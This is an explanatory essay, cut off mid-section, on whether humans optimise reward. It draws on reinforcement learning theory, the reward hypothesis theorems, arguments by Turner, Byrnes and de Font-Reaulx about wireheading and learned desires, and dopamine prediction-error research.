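# Do humans optimise reward? The evidence from neuroscience and psychology

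## What it would mean to optimise reward

In psychology and neuroscience, rewards are the things that people and animals work to get, such as food, money or relief from pain. The neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, says that rewards produce learning, approach behaviour, choice and emotion. Reinforcement learning is the mathematical study of how an agent can learn from its own experience to collect as much reward as possible. It grew partly out of research on animal learning. Computer scientists turned it into working programs, and neuroscientists then adopted it as a model of the brain. One bold hypothesis suggested by this work is that humans maximise reward. Experiments can partly settle whether they do, but the answer also depends on what "reward" means, and people who disagree often mean different things by the word.

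A woman at a party turns down a drug. She believes it would feel wonderful, but she still doesn't want it. Is she maximising reward?

### Four meanings of reward

The plainest meaning of reward is the *outcome*, a thing or event that an experimenter counts as good for the subject, such as juice for a monkey or points for a student. For the same behaviour, the woman would have earned no reward if an experimenter had counted doses of the drug, but she might have earned a perfect score if he had counted turning up for work on Monday. The word "reward" on its own works best for this meaning, because an experimenter can hand over and count outcomes.

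In ordinary English, "reward" suggests *felt pleasure*. The woman gave up the strongest pleasure on offer that evening. But she may still have more pleasure over the next ten years than she would have had as a regular user, so whether someone optimises pleasure depends on the period considered.

Neuroscientists often use "reward" to mean a *reward signal*, which is activity in the brain that strengthens or weakens whatever preceded it. A person need not feel such a signal or want it. The drug would presumably have set off a large one. But she has never taken it, so no signal has strengthened the act of taking it. Years of smaller signals, set off by things like a parent's approval or relief at having stayed out of trouble, may have strengthened her habit of saying no. So reward signals could have produced her refusal, even though by refusing she missed a large one.

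Finally, the *reward function* is the rule in a model that assigns each state or outcome a number for its immediate worth. A modeller can give a clear head +1 and intoxication −5, and the woman then maximises reward perfectly. But any behaviour counts as maximisation under a function that assigns 1 to whatever the person did and 0 to everything else. The claim that a person maximises reward is informative only if the modeller fixes the function in advance, or estimates it from some of the person's choices and uses it to predict others.

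The philosopher Julia Haas points out in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, that neoclassical economists mostly treat value as a theoretical construct, claiming only that people choose *as if* they maximised some internal quantity. Neuroeconomists make the stronger claim that brains compute subjective values and compare options by them. Evidence for the "as if" claim is only about what people choose, so it doesn't show how their brains produce those choices.

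A programmer writes a machine's reward function, but nobody writes one for a person. Experiences such as tastes and embraces don't come with reward values, so something in the organism has to turn sensations into rewards. Haas describes two proposals for how this happens. Evolution may have supplied mechanisms that convert certain sensations, such as the taste of food, into reward. People may also set themselves goals, such as marrying or going to graduate school, and register reward according to how close they are to reaching them. Haas regards the two proposals as compatible and remains provisionally agnostic about how rewards are assigned.

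### Three claims about people

People who say that humans optimise reward may be making any of three claims. The *learning claim* is that reward signals shape human behaviour. The *aim claim* is that people ultimately pursue reward itself, whether the signal or the pleasure. The *performance claim* is that people's choices get them close to the most reward available. Any one of these claims can be true of a person even if the other two are false.

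A boy learns to look after his little sister because his parents beam at him whenever he does. Their approval sets off reward signals, which strengthen the habit until he looks after her even when nobody is watching and when he would have more fun elsewhere. Through these signals he has come to care about his sister herself, and he gives up a good deal of reward for her sake.

The aim claim would be true of a man who reads a treatise on hedonism, finds it convincing and decides to live only for pleasure. The book recommends oysters and opera. He dislikes both but persists with them for years because he cannot find a flaw in the argument. Pleasure is his ultimate aim, but he gets very little of it, and his disappointments never change what he does.

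The performance claim can be true by luck. For example, a volunteer in a laboratory might choose between two slot machines that pay out points. Her brother has told her always to press the left one, and she does so out of loyalty, without looking at the payouts. The left machine happens to pay more on average, so she earns as many points as anyone could expect to, although she did not learn to press left from the points and has no interest in them.

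Most of the dispute concerns the step from the learning claim to the aim claim. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who thinks the step is invalid, offers a test for the aim claim in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, such an agent would choose the reward of eating pizza without eating any over eating pizza without the reward. It need not think explicitly about reward. The boy would not be a reward optimizer if he preferred his sister's actual safety to the glow of having looked after her.

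The test is hard to apply in practice because the pizza and the reward ordinarily arrive together, so a person pursuing one behaves like a person pursuing the other. The best evidence about the aim claim comes from unusual circumstances in which a person gets one without the other.

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, describes the same difficulty as a puzzle about what reward could correspond to in people. In standard reinforcement learning, a single quantity both updates the learner and is what the learner tries to obtain. In people, the natural candidates for what updates the learner are simple, innate signals from *primary reinforcers*, outcomes such as sugar or pain relief that produce a reward signal without prior learning. But many people would say they are trying to obtain something quite different, such as their children's flourishing or the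 proof of a theorem. If no one thing in a person plays both roles, "people optimise reward" has no single meaning that could be true or false.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In a reinforcement learning problem, an agent in some *state* chooses an *action*. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes the environment by the probability of each next state and each reward, given the current state and action. This format suits neuroscience experiments, which tend to consist of repeated trials in a setting the experimenter controls. The agent chooses according to its *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy can be anything from a table of habits to the result of long calculation.

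*Value* is the total future reward that an agent can expect from a state or an action, given its policy, with later reward usually counting for less. In Haas's example, drinking coffee is rewarding. Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but it has value because it leads to the coffee. Much of what people do is like grinding the beans, so the fact that people do unpleasant things is not evidence against any of the three claims.

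The usual way to add up future reward is the *discounted return*:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $G_t$ is the return from time $t$, each $R$ is the reward at a later step, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The value of a state is the average return the agent gets by starting there and following its policy.

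Suppose that grinding the beans is a small nuisance with a reward of −1, brewing is neutral at 0, and drinking is worth 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the return is

$$-1 + (0.9 \times 0) + (0.81 \times 10) = 7.1$$

If the alternative is a glass of juice now, worth 4 with nothing to follow, coffee has the higher return. If $\gamma$ is 0.5 instead, the coffee is worth only −1 + 0 + (0.25 × 10) = 1.5, and juice is the better choice. The coffee drinker and the juice drinker are both maximising their discounted return, but with different values of $\gamma$. An observer who sees someone choose the juice therefore can't call it a failure to maximise without knowing how steeply that person discounts. If the observer is free to pick $\gamma$ afterwards, this becomes another easy way to make people's choices look optimal.

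Agents do not start out knowing these values, so they estimate them and correct the estimates using a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward previously predicted. *Temporal-difference learning* corrects an earlier estimate as soon as a newer one differs from it, without waiting for the final outcome. In Haas's version of the weather example, Monday's forecast gives a 90 per cent chance of rain on Saturday and Tuesday's gives 60, so the learner lowers Monday's estimate on Tuesday. Similarly, a coffee drinker who opens the tin and finds it empty has a negative prediction error at that moment, well before he would have been drinking. Many dopamine neurons fire in a pattern that resembles such errors, which is the main reason neuroscientists took up the theory.

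An agent can also use what it has learned in different ways. *Model-free* choice relies on stored values built up from past outcomes, while *model-based* choice uses a model of the world to work out consequences. Suppose the coffee drinker's doctor tells him that coffee is making him ill. Using a model, he can work out at once that grinding the beans will lead to illness, and leave them alone. If he relies on stored values instead, he will keep reaching for the grinder until some bad mornings have lowered the value of doing so.

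Reward can produce a model-free habit that involves no thought of reward. A textbook model-based planner, by contrast, uses predicted reward to calculate which action to take, so "it aims at reward" is close to a literal description. Even then, the planner predicts whatever its reward function assigns numbers to, which in a person might be pleasure or a sister's safety.

### From the law of effect to reinforcement learning

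The learning claim is much older than the mathematics. Edward Thorndike proposed the *law of effect* in *Animal Intelligence* (1911), based on experiments with animals, including cats that had to escape from closed boxes. According to this law, when satisfaction closely follows a response, the response becomes more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur there. Discomfort weakens the connection, and greater satisfaction or discomfort produces a greater change. Timing matters a great deal. Thorndike expected a cat to learn quickly to turn a button if this opened the door after one second, but he thought it would almost certainly never learn if the door took five hundred seconds to open.

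Thorndike defined satisfaction by behaviour, not by pleasure. A satisfying state of affairs is one that "the animal does nothing to avoid", and often acts to attain and preserve. His 1911 account already allowed for a gap between a reward signal and a person's interests, because he did not think that what satisfies an animal is always good for it. He listed overeating and drunkenness among the most potent human satisfiers, and he explained morphine addiction by the idea that satisfaction depends on the momentary condition of the nerve cells, not on the welfare of the whole animal.

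On the psychologist Eliot Hearst's reading of Thorndike, the effect of a cat's response was a catalyst that stamped in a bond between the situation and the response. The cat came to feel like making the response, without aiming at satisfaction or expecting anything. This is the learning claim without the aim claim.

B. F. Skinner went further and removed satisfaction from the account. *Science and Human Behavior* (1953) defines a reinforcer solely by the fact that it reinforces. To find out whether an event is a reinforcer for a given organism, one notes how often the organism makes some response, lets the event follow the response, and sees whether the frequency changes. Critics replied that this makes the theory empty. Robert Claiborne restated Skinner's law as the claim that an action becomes more likely if its consequence makes it more likely. Skinner had foreseen this problem and argued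 that classifying events by their effects is an ordinary empirical procedure, which becomes circular only if one goes on to say that an event strengthens behaviour *because* it is reinforcing. That answer seems right as far as it goes. The law has empirical content when an event that strengthened one response turns out to strengthen another, but loses it when a theorist infers a hidden reinforcer behind every act.

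Edward Tolman's experiments on *latent learning* raised a different early objection. According to the textbook *Psych in Real Life*, one group of rats found food at the end of a maze from the start, while another group wandered the maze for ten days without any. On the eleventh day the experimenters gave the second group food too, and by the next day these rats had caught up with the first group. They must have learned the layout without being rewarded for it. Tolman concluded that they had formed a "cognitive map" but had shown no sign of it until they had a reason to use it.

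Many philosophers and psychologists treat Tolman's 1948 article on cognitive maps as his break with behaviourism. Tyler Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that this reading imposes later psychology on the text. Whichever reading is right, the result is evidence against the strong view that all learning requires reward. Reward still had a role, since food led the rats to use what they had learned. In modern terms, the rats look like model-based agents that learned the transitions of the maze first and the location of reward afterwards. A defender of the strong view could answer that exploring was itself rewarding. That may be right, but the defender would need independent evidence of that reward to avoid the circularity Skinner warned about.

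The modern theory developed from the study of surprise. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces it from Leon Kamin's discovery of *blocking*, in which a rat that has fully learned that one cue predicts an outcome learns little about a second cue added alongside the first. Both cues occur together with the outcome, so closeness in time alone cannot drive learning. The Rescorla–Wagner model expressed this as an equation in which the size of the prediction error determines how much the animal learns, but it treated each trial as a single event. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning, which extended the rule to run from moment to moment and replaced bonds with estimates of value.

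### What each kind of study can bear on

Theoretical arguments can show whether the aim claim follows from the learning claim, or what an agent would do if it could trigger its own reward signal directly (*wireheading*), but they can't show which sort of agent humans are. Recordings from animals bear on the learning claim because they can show whether brains contain the kind of signal the theory needs. Researchers have to switch that signal on or off to find out whether it changes later behaviour. Neither method reveals much about pleasure because, as Schultz remarks, emotions are difficult to investigate in animals.

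Because people can report what they feel, drug experiments in people can test whether the pull of a reward and the pleasure of having it rise and fall together. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson call these wanting and liking. Clinical cases come closest to Turner's test, because a patient with an electrode in the brain may be able to have something like the reward signal without its usual cause. Such patients are few and usually ill, which limits what can be inferred from them about other people.

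Testing the performance claim requires a task with a known best choice. Laboratory tasks provide one, but the experimenter has to stipulate that points or money are the reward. Researchers use experiments on hunger, self-chosen goals, curiosity and effort to study what belongs in a person's reward function. To test the version of the aim claim that concerns pleasure, they also use surveys, diaries and experiments on helping. Surveys and diaries depend on people knowing why they do things, and Skinner thought that a person's own account of what reinforces him was "by no means necessarily reliable".

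## Theoretical arguments for and against reward as the aim of behaviour

If a modeller can choose the reward function after seeing how people behave, any behaviour is consistent with the claim that people maximise reward. The mathematics of reinforcement learning shows how much freedom this gives the modeller.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Suppose a man can spend each evening reading or running, and he always reads. Let $r_1$ be his reward for an evening of reading and $r_2$ his reward for an evening of running. If the choice affects nothing else, reading every night is optimal whenever $r_1 \geq r_2$. Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy this condition, as do −5 and −80. Rewards of 0 and 0 also satisfy it, but they make every choice optimal. If he had run every night, a modeller could have made that optimal by swapping the two rewards. If he had alternated, the modeller could have let reward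 depend on the previous evening, with 1 for a change and 0 for a repeat.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal in the general case, where actions also affect what happens later. There is always at least one, because a function that assigns 0 to everything makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell wanted to reverse reinforcement learning by inferring reward from behaviour, and thought this might reveal what natural systems are optimising. But Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that even perfect information about optimal behaviour is not enough to identify the reward function.

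A student who studies every evening may enjoy studying, or she may dislike it and want a good exam result, and her behaviour looks the same either way. If her university abolishes the exam, she will carry on only if she enjoys studying. A sudden increase in impatience would also help distinguish the two motives, because she would care much less about a distant exam but still enjoy studying as much as before. Cao and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that favour better options but choose with some randomness. An observer can recover such an agent's reward, up to a constant, by watching it at two different levels of impatience (discount factors) or in sufficiently different environments. The proof requires the reward function to stay the same throughout, which nobody can guarantee for a person, because her tastes may change when her circumstances do.

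It is safer to define the reward in advance. For example, an experimenter can announce that points are the reward, or a neuroscientist can choose a particular brain signal as the reward.

### Goals that fit a reward function

Sutton's more ambitious *reward hypothesis* holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) asked exactly what goals must be like for this to be true.

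Some reward function fits anything a person does, so finding one doesn't settle whether he aims at reward. A goal also ranks the things he doesn't do. If a man chooses to read but thinks running would be a decent second best and drinking a disaster, a reward function has to get that whole ranking right, which is harder than making reading come out on top.

Bowling and colleagues represent a goal as a set of preferences between *histories*, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. They take four conditions on these preferences from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility:

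- *Completeness*: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: her preferences never go round in a circle.
- *Independence*: if she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
- *Continuity*: if she ranks the apple above the banana and the banana above the chocolate, then some weighting of the coin makes her indifferent between a certain banana and a toss for the apple or the chocolate.

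Preferences meet these conditions exactly when there is a utility function, $u$, whose expected value is higher for the gambles the person prefers. A modeller can then turn utility into reward by paying her, at each moment, the amount by which the latest event has changed the utility of her whole history. The trouble is that this reward may depend on everything that has ever happened to her. Standard reinforcement learning uses a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the most recent experience. For that, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*. Put in terms of utility, it requires that

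$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $t \cdot h$ is an event $t$ followed by a history $h$, $r(t)$ is the reward for the event, and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that can differ from event to event. Suppose a week by the sea is worth 10 more to someone than a week at the office, and $\gamma$ for a train journey is 0.9. Then the journey followed by the sea is worth 9 more than the journey followed by the office. The journey can shrink the difference but can't reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward with this kind of discount represents a person's preferences if and only if those preferences meet all five conditions.

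Changes in appetite seem to violate the fifth condition. A hungry man prefers a plate of pasta to a walk, but after eating one plate he prefers the walk to a second. The modeller can avoid the violation by treating pasta eaten hungry and pasta eaten full as different experiences, but the reward function must then depend on the state of the man's body as well as on what he eats.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already proved that some goals have no Markov reward. Their examples concern abstract agents, but a man who wants one tea and one coffee a day, in either order, illustrates the problem. Let $b_T$ and $b_C$ be his rewards for tea and coffee at breakfast, and $a_T$ and $a_C$ his rewards for them in the afternoon. Whatever the numbers are,

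$$(b_T + a_C) + (b_C + a_T) = (b_T + a_T) + (b_C + a_C)$$

The left side adds up the two mixed days he wants, and the right side adds up a day of only tea and a day of only coffee. If the two mixed days tie for best, the unmixed days must tie with them, because otherwise the right side would be smaller than the left. So no set of numbers makes only the mixed days best.

The tea drinker's case is not unusual. Abel and colleagues randomly drew sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small artificial environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every batch, some of the sets had no suitable reward function. Sets with more varied policies were less likely to have one.

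His problem is solved if the afternoon reward can depend on what he drank at breakfast. Since he remembers breakfast, a modeller can include that memory in the description of his present state. People remember a great deal, so impossibility results of this kind mostly show how much a human reward function would have to take into account.

Another of Abel and colleagues' examples is harder to express as reward, because the goal concerns what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. For instance, a woman may want to be the sort of person who would return a lost wallet, although she will never find one. Her life goes the same way whether or not she is that sort of person, so a reward based on what happens in it can't distinguish the two. Bowling and colleagues exclude such goals by assumption, since they compare policies only by the histories they produce. That may suit engineers,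 but many people seem to care about what they would do in situations they never face.

A modeller who adds memories and bodily needs to the state is also deciding how the person divides up the world. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, the philosopher Sara Aronowitz (2024) argues that this division contains some of the person's values. She imagines Masha, an atheist raised in a religious Jewish household, whose thoughts, feelings and speech are all secular. But when Masha plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", and she may choose a different lunch than if she had asked "spicy or not?". If Aronowitz is right, a complete list of Masha's rewards would not be enough to work out everything she values or what she will eat. One could reply that the question is only a leftover habit. Aronowitz allows that her argument doesn't apply to ideal agents, who don't need to simplify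 the world before choosing.

Some goals are hard to express as reward because reward must be a single number. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must reject incomparable and incommensurable goals. Suppose a woman prefers neither a career as a lawyer nor one as a clarinettist, and an extra £100 a year for the lawyer doesn't settle the choice. She isn't indifferent, because the extra money would then decide it. Her preferences are incomplete, so no reward function represents them.

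Independence can fail as well. A mother wants to earn as much as possible, provided that she averages at least ten hours a week with her children. Job A pays £40,000 and leaves ten hours, job B pays £100,000 and leaves eight, and job C is unpaid and leaves twelve. She prefers A to B, because B breaks her rule. A coin toss between A and C gives an average of £20,000 and eleven hours. A toss between B and C gives £50,000 and ten hours, which satisfies her rule, so she prefers the second toss. Mixing A and B each with C therefore reverses her preference between them. Bowling and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that goals with such constraints don't always meet their conditions.

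Skalse and Abate draw a blunter conclusion in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. They prove that no single-number Markov reward can express goals with several objectives, aversion to risk, or "modal" goals, which concern what remains possible, such as always being able to get home. They take this to refute Sutton. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) adds exact conditions for when a Markov reward can express a given ordering of policies. The two sides disagree more about how to describe these results than about the mathematics. Whether the results matter for claims about people depends on whether people have goals like the mother's, and some probably do.

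Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and other psychologists showed that people's behaviour departs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's model. Bowling and colleagues respond that having a goal is distinct from how one behaves in pursuing it, so a person could pursue an orderly goal in a disorderly way. That is possible, but a person's choices are the usual evidence about her goals. If disorderly choices don't count against an orderly goal, it becomes much harder to find out whether anyone has one.

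They also separate Sutton's hypothesis from the *reward-is-enough* hypothesis of David Silver and colleagues (2021), which holds that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. In reply, *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* criticises the assumption that a single number is enough. Even if it is enough, the hypothesis is about what could produce abilities such as perception and language, not about what the resulting agent cares about. For example, a simple reward in a complicated world might produce a clever animal that cares only about its young.

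*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that researchers in the field also use "goal" in two ways, sometimes to mean maximising reward and sometimes to mean an accomplishment such as grasping a spoon. If Sutton's hypothesis holds for people, evolution shaped their reward signals over millions of years to steer them towards such accomplishments, but it doesn't follow that someone who reaches for a spoon wants the signal.

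### Learning from reward without wanting it

Turner's argument against that inference begins with the example of a woman who goes out for pizza with her friends after work. When she takes a bite, the taste triggers a reward signal in her brain. A process called *credit assignment* then identifies the thoughts and decisions that led to the signal and makes them more likely in similar situations. This strengthens her thoughts that it would be fun to see her friends, that the pizza shop was nearby and that it was time to take out her wallet. She hadn't been thinking about reward signals, so the reward does not strengthen any thought about them.

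After many such evenings, she seeks out friends and pizza. Later she reads about reward signals in a textbook and learns that a device could produce them directly. She judges the device, like anything else, by what she already cares about, and it offers her neither friends nor pizza. She can also foresee that each use would make her more inclined to use it again, until she no longer cared about her friends, which gives her a reason to avoid it. Turner thinks this is why people usually don't wirehead.

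Turner argues that training need not produce reward-seekers, even though it favours whatever collects the most reward. Evolution favoured whatever left the most descendants, yet it didn't produce people who care chiefly about leaving descendants. Moreover, a process that favours pursuing reward equally favours pursuing anything that always accompanies it. If all the good pizza comes from a shop with a red door, rewarding the pursuit of good pizza also rewards heading for red doors.

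Theorems also prove that certain learning algorithms converge on the policy that earns the most reward. Turner observes that if these theorems applied to people, a person's own brain could force him to become a drug addict. The high reward of a drug on the other side of the world would raise the value of the flight there, then the value of buying the ticket, and eventually everyone would travel to get the drug. The theorems hold for learners that explore everything thoroughly, which people don't do, partly because trying everything even once would soon kill them.

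Turner's argument depends heavily on what people are thinking when the reward arrives. He accepts that, by the same reasoning, someone who picks up a slice while thinking "this is going to feel so good" will act more and more for the sake of how things feel. In 2025 he added that language models learn from human text before any training by reward, so they may already have thoughts about reward that such training could strengthen. Children are in a similar position, since adults tell them that food is yummy long before they can buy it themselves.

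Turner also suspects that most people, unless they were really hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure is the reward, then by his own test these people are reward optimisers when it comes to pizza. He doubts that pleasure is the same as the brain's prediction errors, which gives him some grounds to resist this inference. But the more plausible form of his conclusion is the modest one he endorses, that people have some desire for reward, usually weaker than their other desires.

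Turner was writing mainly about model-free learning, whereas people also plan. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with a view to AI safety, describes planners in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He imagines an agent with desires and a demon that edits them. The agent understands the world, but the demon sees only the reward signal and how strongly the agent desired what has just happened. If the agent desired it by 10 points and the reward is −5, the demon lowers the agent's desire for whatever the agent is thinking about then. Because the demon follows simple rules of thumb, the agent's desires need not end up consistent with one another.

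A planner of this kind can't find out the actual reward for something that hasn't happened yet. A man deciding whether to see a film again can't check in advance how much reward his brain will produce. He can only judge the plan by his learned desires, and he sometimes finds that he liked the film better the second time. In a later essay, *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes explains that training makes learned value approximate the true reward, but that the two will differ in situations unlike those in training.

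Most people would not want to use a wireheading device, even if they expected a large reward from it. A father may correctly predict that the device would give him an enormous reward signal and still find the idea repellent, because he judges the plan by his present desires. Many of those desires concern his children, whom he would neglect if he used the device. Byrnes wouldn't mind if his tastes drifted from chocolate ice cream to strawberry, but he would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children.

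Byrnes uses an idea similar to Kamin's blocking to explain why the father doesn't come to want reward signals themselves, even though he knows they accompany everything he enjoys. If the father learned as a boy to expect a reward of 10 from sweets, and sweets now bring exactly that, the prediction error is zero. When he later reads that a certain neural signal predicts the same reward, there is no error left to make the idea of that signal attractive. Timing may also keep him from wanting the signals, if credit goes mainly to thoughts that come slightly before the reward.

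Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, which is wanting more reward if other things are equal, from a strong one, which is wanting only reward. If wireheading amounts to hedonism, which he doubts is quite right, he thinks almost everyone has the weak drive and almost nobody has the strong one.

Blocking protects people only from rewards they already predict. The first dose of a powerful drug may bring far more reward than expected, and the large prediction error will strengthen desire for whatever the person has in mind at the time, quite possibly the drug. On Byrnes's account, people should therefore find it much easier to refuse such a reward before trying it than after. Patients who have stimulated their own brains through electrodes are an obvious group in which to check this.

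Byrnes uses "desire" for anything that makes a person do one thing rather than another, so his claim that people do what they most desire is nearly a tautology and can't be tested. His substantive claims are about where desires come from and what they are about. He also describes the agent and the demon together as a reward-maximising system. So a person's brain might, in a loose sense, work to maximise reward while the person tries to do something else.

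### Whether planners pursue reward

A defender of the claim that people aim at reward can start from the same facts about planning. In important decisions, people imagine where their options would lead and estimate how rewarding each would be. An agent with accurate estimates that always chose the highest-rated option would maximise reward. People may be trying to do this but doing it badly, because they picture only a few vivid outcomes and take a rough average. For example, someone who turns down a lifetime of artificial bliss may picture his abandoned family so clearly that this one unpleasant prediction outweighs all the pleasant ones. If so, people who reason better should be more consistent hedonists, which researchers could in principle test.

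This reply depends on what people estimate when they plan. Suppose that two fathers both plan, and both learned their desires from reward. A scientist they trust tells them that a device would give them more reward than they have ever had, and both believe it. The first father's plans rest on estimates of reward itself, so he raises his estimate and wants the device. The second father's plans rest on learned desires for particular things, such as his children's company, so the news gives him no new desire. Which father real people resemble depends on whether people can acquire a desire by reasoning about reward, or only by experiencing it.

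Defenders of the claim that reward is the aim of behaviour can also point out that a learning process with no aims may produce a learner that has them. For example, a program might learn by trial and error to choose between two levers, when only the left one gives a reward. A simple program learns to press left. If the reward moves to the right lever, it keeps pressing left until a good deal more training has undone the habit. A program that can use its record of past rewards may instead learn to press whichever lever has been giving them. When the reward moves, this program switches after perhaps five unrewarded presses, without any further training. It now pursues reward, although nothing in the training process represented levers or aims.

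People can follow a good outcome when its source changes, as they do when they change restaurants after a good cook leaves. So it is a mistake to argue that people can't aim at reward merely because reward works by strengthening the behaviour that came before it. But a program that has learned to follow payments from levers is following an outcome, and a person who follows good cooking from one restaurant to another may have no interest in a reward signal in his own head.

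### Reward signals as evidence

To solve his puzzle about reward, de Font-Reaulx tries to explain what the second father's estimates are estimates of, if they don't estimate the reward signal. He first considers two ways that the same thing could both teach a person and be her target, and then separates the two roles.

*Nativists* identify reward with the innate signals from primary reinforcers, which suits its teaching role. But de Font-Reaulx objects that this makes science and love mere means to more of these signals. It also implies that the best life would be spent pressing a button that produced them, whereas people regard compulsive scrolling on a phone as a problem and can resist it when they reflect. Neither objection is decisive. A hedonist will agree that love is a means to something else, and a nativist can reply that scrolling for hours is a poor way to obtain reward, so nativism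 also implies that people are right to resist it.

On the *goal-based* view, reward is success in whatever a person wants for its own sake. Psychologists have run experiments on whether reaching a self-chosen goal works as a reward. The view fits the way people ordinarily explain one another's actions, but de Font-Reaulx thinks it leads to a regress. People acquire many of their goals, presumably by learning. If learning needs a target and goals are the target, it is unclear what guided the learning of the first goal. The regress would stop if people began with a few innate goals and built others on them, but then the goal-based view would depend on the nativist one. De Font-Reaulx adds that proving Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, plays a very different part in someone's life from eating calories.

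De Font-Reaulx's own view is *evidentialism*. Reward signals teach, and what they teach about is a further quantity that he calls *basic value*, which is the real target. He compares this with seeing how far away something is. Light on the retina updates a person's estimate of the distance, but the estimate is about the distance, and nobody walks across a room in order to change the light on his retina. In the simplest version,

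$$r = \theta + \varepsilon$$

where $r$ is the reward signal, $\theta$ is basic value and $\varepsilon$ is error. Standard temporal-difference learning is the special case in which the error is always zero. If the errors merely average out to zero, the ordinary learning rule still arrives at the right values under suitable conditions. If they lean one way, it doesn't. De Font-Reaulx's example is an agent whose basic value lies in healthy eating but whose signal responds to sugar.

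This gives a different explanation of why people refuse to wirehead. A signal from a device is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and someone who knows where it came from can discount it. Reflection can also change a desire without any new reward, as when a man who wants a doughnut reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less. In a forum comment under the name paul dfr, de Font-Reaulx adds that an agent unsure whether its reward signal is accurate has reason to avoid irreversible actions, since later evidence may show that it was wrong about what was valuable.

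The AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell hold a similar view, that reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values. In their example, someone eats escamoles for the first time, enjoys them and concludes that they are good. She then learns that they are ant larvae and feels disgusted. She partly discounts the disgust because she decides it is probably an automatic reaction to insects, which she would have had whatever her values were. Wentworth and Lorell also treat remarks such as "I thought I wanted that, but I was wrong" as evidence that people have beliefs about their values, which can be mistaken. However, the speaker might equally be describing a desire that has changed.

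Wentworth and Lorell differ from de Font-Reaulx over what the evidence is about. He thinks it concerns a single quantity that never changes, while they think that people value many different things and that some estimates of value may not correspond to anything real. A commenter on their essay raised the case of a sadist who feels good whenever he hurts someone but avoids doing it because he doesn't endorse it. Wentworth and Lorell can say that the pleasure is evidence he has learned to distrust, though it is also natural to say that he values hurting people and that his other values outweigh this one. Their reading would need some way to tell when he was right to distrust a pleasure, because he could give the same excuse for any pleasure he disapproved of.

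De Font-Reaulx's account has a related difficulty. He defines basic value by its role in the mind, as the quantity that drives motivation in proportion to its size, and leaves open whether anything in the world makes estimates of it accurate. In his example, a man called Kurt pursues holiness, and everything Kurt does can be explained even if holiness doesn't exist. People can misjudge a distance because there is a real distance for their estimate to differ from. If nothing in the world settles how holy Kurt's actions are, it is hard to see what would make one of his reward signals misleading. This matters because the explanation of why people refuse to wirehead depends on some signals being misleading.

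Writers also risk settling the dispute by how they define "reward". De Font-Reaulx offers "true reward" as another name for basic value, and he holds that every motivation tracks the expected amount of it. In that sense people do aim at reward, and he denies only that they aim at the reward signal.

Knowledge doesn't always weaken desire as de Font-Reaulx's comparison with illusions suggests. Many smokers know what nicotine does and still want a cigarette. De Font-Reaulx could answer that an optical illusion also still looks the same to someone who knows the trick. But that person, unlike the smoker, can act on the knowledge without effort. Evidentialism may be a better description of how a rational agent would treat its rewards than of how people treat theirs.

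An experiment could help decide whether people treat reward signals as evidence. Suppose two groups try the same pleasant new drink, and the experimenter then tells one group that a tasteless drug in the cup caused the pleasure. He offers everybody the drink again, this time without the drug. If people treat reward signals as evidence, those who know about the drug should want the drink less. A purely model-free learner would want it just as much in either group, because it had already stored the drink's value before the explanation.

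## Recordings of dopamine neurons in animals

Turner's pizza eater, Byrnes's demon and de Font-Reaulx's fallible evidence all depend on a teaching signal in the brain. The leading candidate is dopamine, a chemical that certain midbrain neurons release into the striatum, the frontal cortex and other regions. Researchers can record these neurons while an animal learns and compare their firing with the error that a learning algorithm would compute at the same moment.

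### The error that drives learning

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how much an animal learns from one trial:

$$\Delta V = \alpha\,(\lambda - V_{\text{total}})$$

Here $\Delta V$ is the change in the strength of a cue's association with an outcome, $\lambda$ (lambda) is the greatest strength the outcome can support, and $V_{\text{total}}$ is the combined strength of all the cues present. The learning rate, $\alpha$ (alpha), depends on how noticeable the cue and the outcome are. The expression in brackets is the prediction error.

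The rule can explain Kamin's blocking because it uses the total. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes a version in which a rat first learns that a light predicts food, and the experimenter then adds a sound to the light.

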